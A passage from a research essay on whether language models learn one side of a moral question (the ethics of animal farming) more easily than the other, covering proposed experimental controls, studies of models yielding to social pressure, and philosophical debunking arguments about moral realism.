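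These beliefs still gave way more easily than trained ones, even though they looked genuine inside the model. In one test, when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the new model defended its prompted beliefs less often than models trained separately on each fact did. But a tool for reading its internal activity found no more signs of falsehood when it repeated a prompted false fact than when it repeated a true one.

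Slocum and colleagues report that implanted beliefs were at least as deep in larger models as in smaller ones, which is evidence against faster reversion here. This is compatible with the Qwen rebound results, since a larger model could be harder to talk out of a belief and still learn faster from opposing examples. A finding about one kind of reversion therefore may not apply to another.

Moral views may also behave differently, because a challenger can't refute them by citing a measurement. The debate test would also need changes, because a language model acting as challenger may argue better for the side it favours, which would make the copy trained toward the other side look less durable. Models also tend to agree with whoever is pressing them, so a copy that gives in may be yielding to pressure, not returning to an earlier view. Asking both copies to reconsider the question at length,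 without suggesting an answer, would avoid both problems. If both then moved toward the untouched model's score, reasoning would be undoing the fine-tuning. If both moved toward "wrong", even past that score, the pretraining prior alone would not explain it.

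## Could an asymmetry show anything beyond the pretraining prior?

An asymmetry could show that something besides a model's starting stance affects how it learns a moral view. That influence would still come from pretraining, because a base model has no other source of information about morality. The useful question is which feature of the pretraining text is responsible, but even a clear answer would not show whether either moral view is true.

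### What "beyond" can mean

A model can pick up a leaning from pretraining text that states the verdict directly, or from text that states other things from which the verdict follows. Suppose that 70% of the web pages that judge animal farming call it acceptable and 30% call it wrong. A model that only reproduced those frequencies would start with log-odds of about 0.85 in favor of "acceptable". But the web also contains many claims that pigs suffer and that it is wrong to cause suffering without good reason. If the model combined these claims and started with log-odds of 0.5 in favor of "wrong", its stance would be 1.35 away from where direct statements alone would put it.

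The pretraining prior is the combined result, 0.5 in this example. Accounting for the starting stance therefore removes some of the effect of inference as well as the effect of frequency. Any asymmetry that remains can still come from pretraining, because a single score doesn't show why a model favours a verdict. One model may favour "wrong" because that verdict was common in its text, and another because the verdict fits what it has learned about pain, harm and blame. Both could start at 0.5, but the second might need more passages to move toward "acceptable" because those passages conflict with more of what it has learned.

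### Four explanations

The simplest explanation of an asymmetry is that the pretraining text asserts one side's verdict more often than the other's. This explanation also has the most evidence, since models' political stances closely match those in their corpora. Frequency could even explain some of the asymmetry that remains when the question is worded so that the model's starting score is zero. A model that has seen ten arguments against farming for every one in favour still has more to build on when it is fine-tuned toward "wrong". If frequency is the cause, the asymmetry should track how often each verdict appears in the pretraining text, and it should reverse if researchers reverse those frequencies.

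One view may also be easier to learn because it is more coherent, meaning that it is simpler or fits better with the model's other learned commitments. All of a model's views share the same parameters, so a view that agrees with the rest may require smaller changes. Most people who accept farming pigs would object to farming dogs, and a model trained toward their view has to learn which animals may be farmed. The opposing view needs fewer such distinctions. A defender of farming could reply that "humans may use animals" is just as simple and that only the exception for pets complicates it. Which side is more coherent therefore depends on the exact version of each view. If coherence causes the asymmetry, adding exceptions to either side's passages should make that side harder to learn, and a consistent false view should be as easy to learn as a consistent true one.

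Traces of assistant training could also produce an asymmetry. Recent web text contains many chatbot answers, and some developers add AI-written text to their pretraining data, so a base model may have learned how an assistant discusses ethics. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis, "moral ventriloquism", in which alignment training teaches chat models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads people to it. Some models in the study gave sophisticated justifications for unsophisticated choices. If AI-written text passes this rhetoric on to base models, one arm might learn faster because its passages resemble a chatbot's. The asymmetry should then be absent from base models trained on text that predates chatbots, such as Pythia, whose corpus dates from 2020.

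The most ambitious explanation is that the model's reasoning tracks moral truth. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. To predict arguments well, a model has to learn which conclusions follow from which premises. It might then learn that widely accepted premises lead to a conclusion most writers resist, just as a model can answer a factual question correctly when many web pages get it wrong. This explanation predicts that different model families will favour the same side, that the asymmetry will grow as they reason better, and that it won't depend on how often their training text states each verdict. But coherence predicts much the same, because a conclusion that follows from common human premises fits the rest of their training text whether or not those premises are true.

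### When consistent errors compete with the truth

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because researchers know the right answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of a given type. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would assign the correct solution a 50% probability in both corpora.

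At 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.0% of the probability against random errors but 48.8% against the consistent false rule. The second figure is just below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The models also showed no preference for truth when Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for example by changing every "France" to "Japan".

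Frequency strongly affected the model's preference when the errors were consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90%. Random errors had less influence, even when they were in the majority. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the frequencies.

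Making a false rule more complex by increasing its constants from 1 to 64 did not strengthen the preference for truth. It mattered more whether the model could predict which false answer would appear. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution received 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability when the false answer was unpredictable, but 43.1% to 44.7% when a visible digit in the problem determined it. Krestnikov can't tell whether the lower figures reflect a shift toward the false answers or less confidence in the correct one. Consistency doesn't fully explain the results either, since the correct solution still received 55.6% against the false rule with one constant, and the reason is unclear.

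Applied to morality, these results suggest that a model can learn a consistently argued view about as easily as the opposing one, whether or not the view is true. But if some passages defending farming claim that pigs don't suffer and others claim that they do but that it doesn't matter, that side might be harder to learn because its reasons conflict. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that the other side was easier to learn because it is true. The comparison is only an analogy, since these models learned mathematics in pretraining and no one fine-tuned them toward a moral view.

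Krestnikov also found a measurement problem that affects the stance score. Comparing the correct solution only with the one error in the corpus would have put the preference for truth at 77.6% instead of 59.0%. The model had spread its remaining probability over many errors, so any single error looked unlikely. Similarly, suppose a model gives "wrong" a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among "acceptable", "fine" and "permissible". Comparing only "wrong" with "acceptable" gives odds of three to one and a score of 1.1, although the model has no preference. Researchers should add up the probabilities of all the ways to express each side's answer.

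### Controls that could separate the explanations

On questions where the model starts near zero, the null model predicts no asymmetry, so any that appears needs another explanation. But if researchers score 200 questions and keep the ten closest to zero, some of those ten will have scored near zero only because of measurement error. Researchers should therefore use one set of wordings to select the questions and another to measure the starting scores.

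Arbitrary conventions provide a comparison without moral content. For example, the moral case for driving on the left is no better than the case for driving on the right, and few other beliefs depend on the answer. Researchers could find a convention with the same starting score as the farming question and train mirrored arms on both. If the asymmetries matched, morality would not be needed to explain them. A larger asymmetry on the farming question would count against frequency as the explanation, but either coherence or moral truth could explain it. Researchers would need to choose the convention carefully, because Graham and colleagues found that training on right-leaning economics made a model more likely to turn right at a fork in the road.

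Factual disputes in which the popular answer is false, such as whether people use only 10% of their brains, can show whether the method detects truth at all. If the model learns the correct answer more easily than its starting score predicts, the experiment can detect more than how often each answer appears in the training text. If the model shows no such advantage even for facts, finding none for moral positions would mean little. Researchers should check which answer is more common in the training text as well as among people, because web pages often mention a myth to correct it.

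Open corpora allow researchers to count what the text asserts. Ceron and colleagues did this for policies by having a language model label each document as supporting or opposing a policy. They then calculated

stance of the corpus = (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. The same calculation would work for animal farming, but the labels would need checking. On a test set of news articles, their separate classifier for political leaning missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance in the corpora may be larger than they reported. Even people found some of the labels difficult. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, two annotators' agreement ranged from 0.48 on financial policy to 0.89 on environmental protection.

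For farming, it is also unclear which texts to count as support. A recipe for roast pork presupposes that killing pigs is acceptable but doesn't state it. If recipes count, the view that it is acceptable probably has a huge majority on the web, but it may not have a majority if only explicit verdicts count.

Counts only show a correlation. To test the cause, researchers could pretrain small models on two corpora that differ only in which side's verdict is more common. Suppose the asymmetry index is +0.6 in favour of "wrong" when that verdict is in the majority and −0.2 when the frequencies are exchanged. If frequency and everything else have effects that simply add together, then

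effect of frequency = (0.6 − (−0.2)) ÷ 2 = 0.4

effect of everything else = (0.6 + (−0.2)) ÷ 2 = 0.2

The second figure is the asymmetry that would remain if both verdicts were equally common. To test whether coherence explains it, researchers could build another pair of corpora that also changes the supporting premises, for example by describing pigs as unable to suffer. If the remaining asymmetry reversed too, it would depend on the premises in the text.

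The main limitation is that models small enough to pretrain repeatedly may not be able to reason about morality. Krestnikov's models never solved a multi-step arithmetic problem, even at 86 million parameters. If models of that size didn't favour one moral view over another, that would therefore be weak evidence about models that can follow an argument.

Testing models of several sizes could help fill that gap, but it can't separate coherence from truth as explanations. Larger models learn more connections between topics and also reason better, so both explanations predict that the residual asymmetry will grow with size. But in mathematics, Krestnikov found that the preference for correct solutions over random errors stayed about the same between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

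The table gives the result that each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the asymmetry.

| Control | Frequency of assertion | Coherence | AI-written text | Moral truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score near zero | Little or no asymmetry | Asymmetry remains | Remains if one side's passages resemble a chatbot's | Asymmetry remains |
| Convention with the same starting score | Same asymmetry as the moral question | Less than the moral question | None, unless chatbots favour one answer | None |
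| Popular but false factual answer | Answer most common in the text is easier | Answer that fits other knowledge is easier | Answer chatbots usually give is easier | True answer is easier, if reasoning tracks facts too |
| Counts in the corpus | Asymmetry follows verdicts | Follows supporting premises | Follows the amount of AI-written text | Follows none of these |
| Verdict frequencies exchanged | Reverses | Stays, unless premises also change | Stays, if the AI-written text is unchanged | Stays |
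| Larger models | No growth beyond the null model | Residual grows | Depends on the AI-written text | Residual grows |

The predictions of the coherence and moral truth explanations differ most clearly in the row on corpus counts, and even that difference depends on whether moral reasoning needs true premises. If it can reach the truth from any premises, the side it supports should stay the same when the premises in the corpus change. If it needs true premises, as most reasoning does, false ones would lead it to false conclusions, and the two explanations would predict the same result.

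### Facts and morals under social pressure

The nearest existing comparison of facts with morals used prompts instead of fine-tuning. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. They then repeated the questions with a note claiming that experts or a large majority favoured one answer, which was either the one labelled correct (a helpful note) or the other (a misleading note).

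The researchers measured how often helpful notes corrected answers that were initially wrong (beneficial compliance) and how often misleading notes overturned answers that were initially right (harmful compliance). The ratio of the first rate to the second, A, is above 1 when a model selectively favours correct answers.

| Average over nine models | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
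| Initial accuracy | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Beneficial compliance | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Harmful compliance | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| A (average of the models' ratios) | 1.58 | 1.04 |
| Rank correlation of A with capability | +0.82 | −0.07 |

More capable models, as measured by accuracy on the factual questions, were more selective about facts but no more selective about morals, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness. At face value, this counts against the idea that better reasoning brings models closer to moral truth. If that idea were right, more capable models should have been easier to push toward correct moral answers than away from them.

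But the models' initial accuracy on the moral questions was no better than chance. In both kinds of test, the note contradicts the model's first answer, and only the label determines whether the note counts as helpful or misleading. If the labels are unrelated to how the models answer, they divide the answers into right and wrong effectively at random, and the two rates of switching should be about equal. We would therefore expect a value of A near 1 from the low accuracy alone.

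GPT-4o's accuracy of 48.6% on the moral questions is surprisingly low. Alizadeh and colleagues got 65% from an 8-billion-parameter base model on a test of commonsense morality just by asking it directly. The conversion to a two-option format may have made the questions confusing. Kim and Flanigan still found the same pattern when they kept only questions on which at least seven of the nine models agreed, but the models could agree because they all read a badly converted question the same way.

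The labels are also open to dispute. Kim and Flanigan say they use them as a reference for measurement, not as objective moral truth. A model that ignored a mistaken label would look direction-blind even if its moral judgment were excellent.

The factual result is also less uniform than the averages suggest. Three of the nine models had a ratio below 1 for facts, and the difference between the two domains was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, one-sided test).

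The effect of reasoning is more informative because it depends less on the labels. When the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before each moral answer, both rates of switching rose to about 51%. In a further test, GPT-4o could reason at any length, and misleading notes about expert opinion overturned 56% of its initially correct moral answers, compared with 10% without reasoning. In most of the moral cases they examined where a model gave way, it had adopted the note's claim in its reasoning. For example, one model treated common professional practice as evidence of what is morally acceptable. So reasoning can make a model more responsive to pressure without making it more responsive to good arguments.

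None of this shows how the models would respond to fine-tuning. A closer test would fine-tune models toward opposite answers on factual and moral questions with similar starting scores, then compare how much data each direction needs. The factual questions would show whether the method can detect an advantage for correct answers, and researchers would not have to decide in advance which moral answers are correct.

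### Convergence and truth are separate questions

If all the controls favoured the last explanation, and every model family moved toward "wrong" more easily than toward "acceptable", this would be evidence of convergence among models, but it would not establish a moral truth. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and antirealists deny this. Either side can accept or reject convergence.

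*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online essay, argues that an antirealist influenced by Kant could agree with a realist that all humans would reach the same moral ideals after enough reflection, but deny that this makes the ideals true in the realist's sense. A realist could also agree with an antirealist influenced by Hume that human values differ too much to converge, and still think that one set of values is true. The essay therefore recommends studying what people would accept after considering many arguments, which researchers can do without settling the dispute about truth.

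Convergence might still be some evidence. The online discussion *Could we find evidence for moral realism* suggests that if very different minds, including AI systems, reached the same moral intuitions, this would support both the intuitions and the existence of a truth behind them. It also raises the objection that AI systems may agree with humans because they learned from human data.

This objection is especially strong for language models, because their pretraining corpora are so alike. Suppose models have a 90% chance of converging if they track moral truth and an 80% chance if they only learn from similar text. Observing convergence would then multiply the odds of truth-tracking by only about 1.1 (0.9 ÷ 0.8). The evidence would be much stronger if the models had learned from text with opposed moral leanings, because models that only learn from their text would then be unlikely to converge.

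### The debunking argument

A debunking argument is an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. If a belief's causes would have produced it whether or not it was true, holding the belief is not evidence for it. A compass beside a strong magnet, for example, points toward the magnet wherever north is. Its reading could be right by chance, but it gives no reason to think that north lies in that direction.

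The best-known version about values is in the philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which begins from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. People nearly everywhere believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours. Ancestors with tendencies like these left more descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill offspring that are not their own, our moral judgments would probably have been different.

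Realists then have to explain how natural selection relates to the moral truths they believe in, and Street finds both possible answers unsatisfactory.

If there is no relation, selection has pushed our moral judgments in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by luck, so most of our moral judgments are probably mistaken. Rational reflection can't correct them, because we test moral judgments against other moral judgments, which selection also shaped.

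If moral truths are related to the evolution of our moral judgments, the most obvious explanation is that grasping those truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Street calls this the tracking account. She thinks biology offers a better explanation, the adaptive link account, in which moral judgments were useful because they connected situations with helpful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who felt they ought to feed their children had more surviving children, whether or not any such duty existed. Her account explains the same judgments without assuming independent moral truths.

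Street concludes that realism is mistaken. If moral truths depend on our own attitudes, there is no coincidence to explain. She presents the argument as conditional because it relies on evolutionary claims she considers plausible but speculative.

The argument also applies to a language model, with one more step. Training rewards the model for predicting text, whether or not the moral claims in the text are true. People wrote most of that text, and on Street's account selection shaped their values. A leaning toward "wrong" can therefore be explained at each step without appealing to moral truth. If the model reasons its way to the verdict, it takes its premises from the same text, so the point about contaminated tools applies again. The same is true of a leaning toward "acceptable", so the argument doesn't show which side is right.

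### A realist reply

Realists have attacked both parts of the dilemma. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account against its three main objections. A more common reply accepts that selection did not favour an ability to detect moral truths, but denies that our judgments must therefore be unreliable.

Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, develops this reply from the assumption that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the one who feels it. Selection made us enjoy things that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as nutritious food and our children's welfare, and we tend to value what we enjoy. If pleasure is good, many of the things we value are good because they are pleasant, so selection has pushed our judgments toward the truth without our ancestors having to detect it. Skarsaune calls this a pre-established harmony. Enoch (2010),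 in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers a similar explanation that assumes survival is good.

The obvious objection is that this reply assumes a value judgment to defend value judgments. Someone who doubts every belief that natural selection has shaped will also doubt that pleasure is good. Skarsaune answers that if pleasure is not usually good and pain is not usually bad, then many or most of our beliefs about value are false, and a realist can accept that conclusion. Street does not think that pain rescues realism, and she argues against a realist understanding of why pain is bad.

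Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't settle whether farming animals is wrong. Skarsaune assumes that a creature's pain is bad for that creature. He separates this from the stronger claim that the pain gives everyone a reason to prevent it, and the case against farming needs something like the stronger claim. The reply would support the view that a pig's pain is bad for the pig, which many defenders of farming already accept.

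The reply also means that frequency and moral truth could both explain a model's leaning. If pain is bad, and people who feel pain often write that it is, a model could learn a moral truth by copying the most common verdict. Its leaning would be correct but would give us no more evidence than the human writing it came from.

A model would provide independent evidence only if it reached a verdict that its training text didn't supply. Street imagined people who had evolved like lions, and researchers could pretrain a model on a corpus written as if by such people. If the model condemned killing a rival's offspring, it would not have learned this from the verdicts in the text. The researchers would still have to check whether the corpus contained other values, such as sympathy for the injured, that implied the same conclusion.
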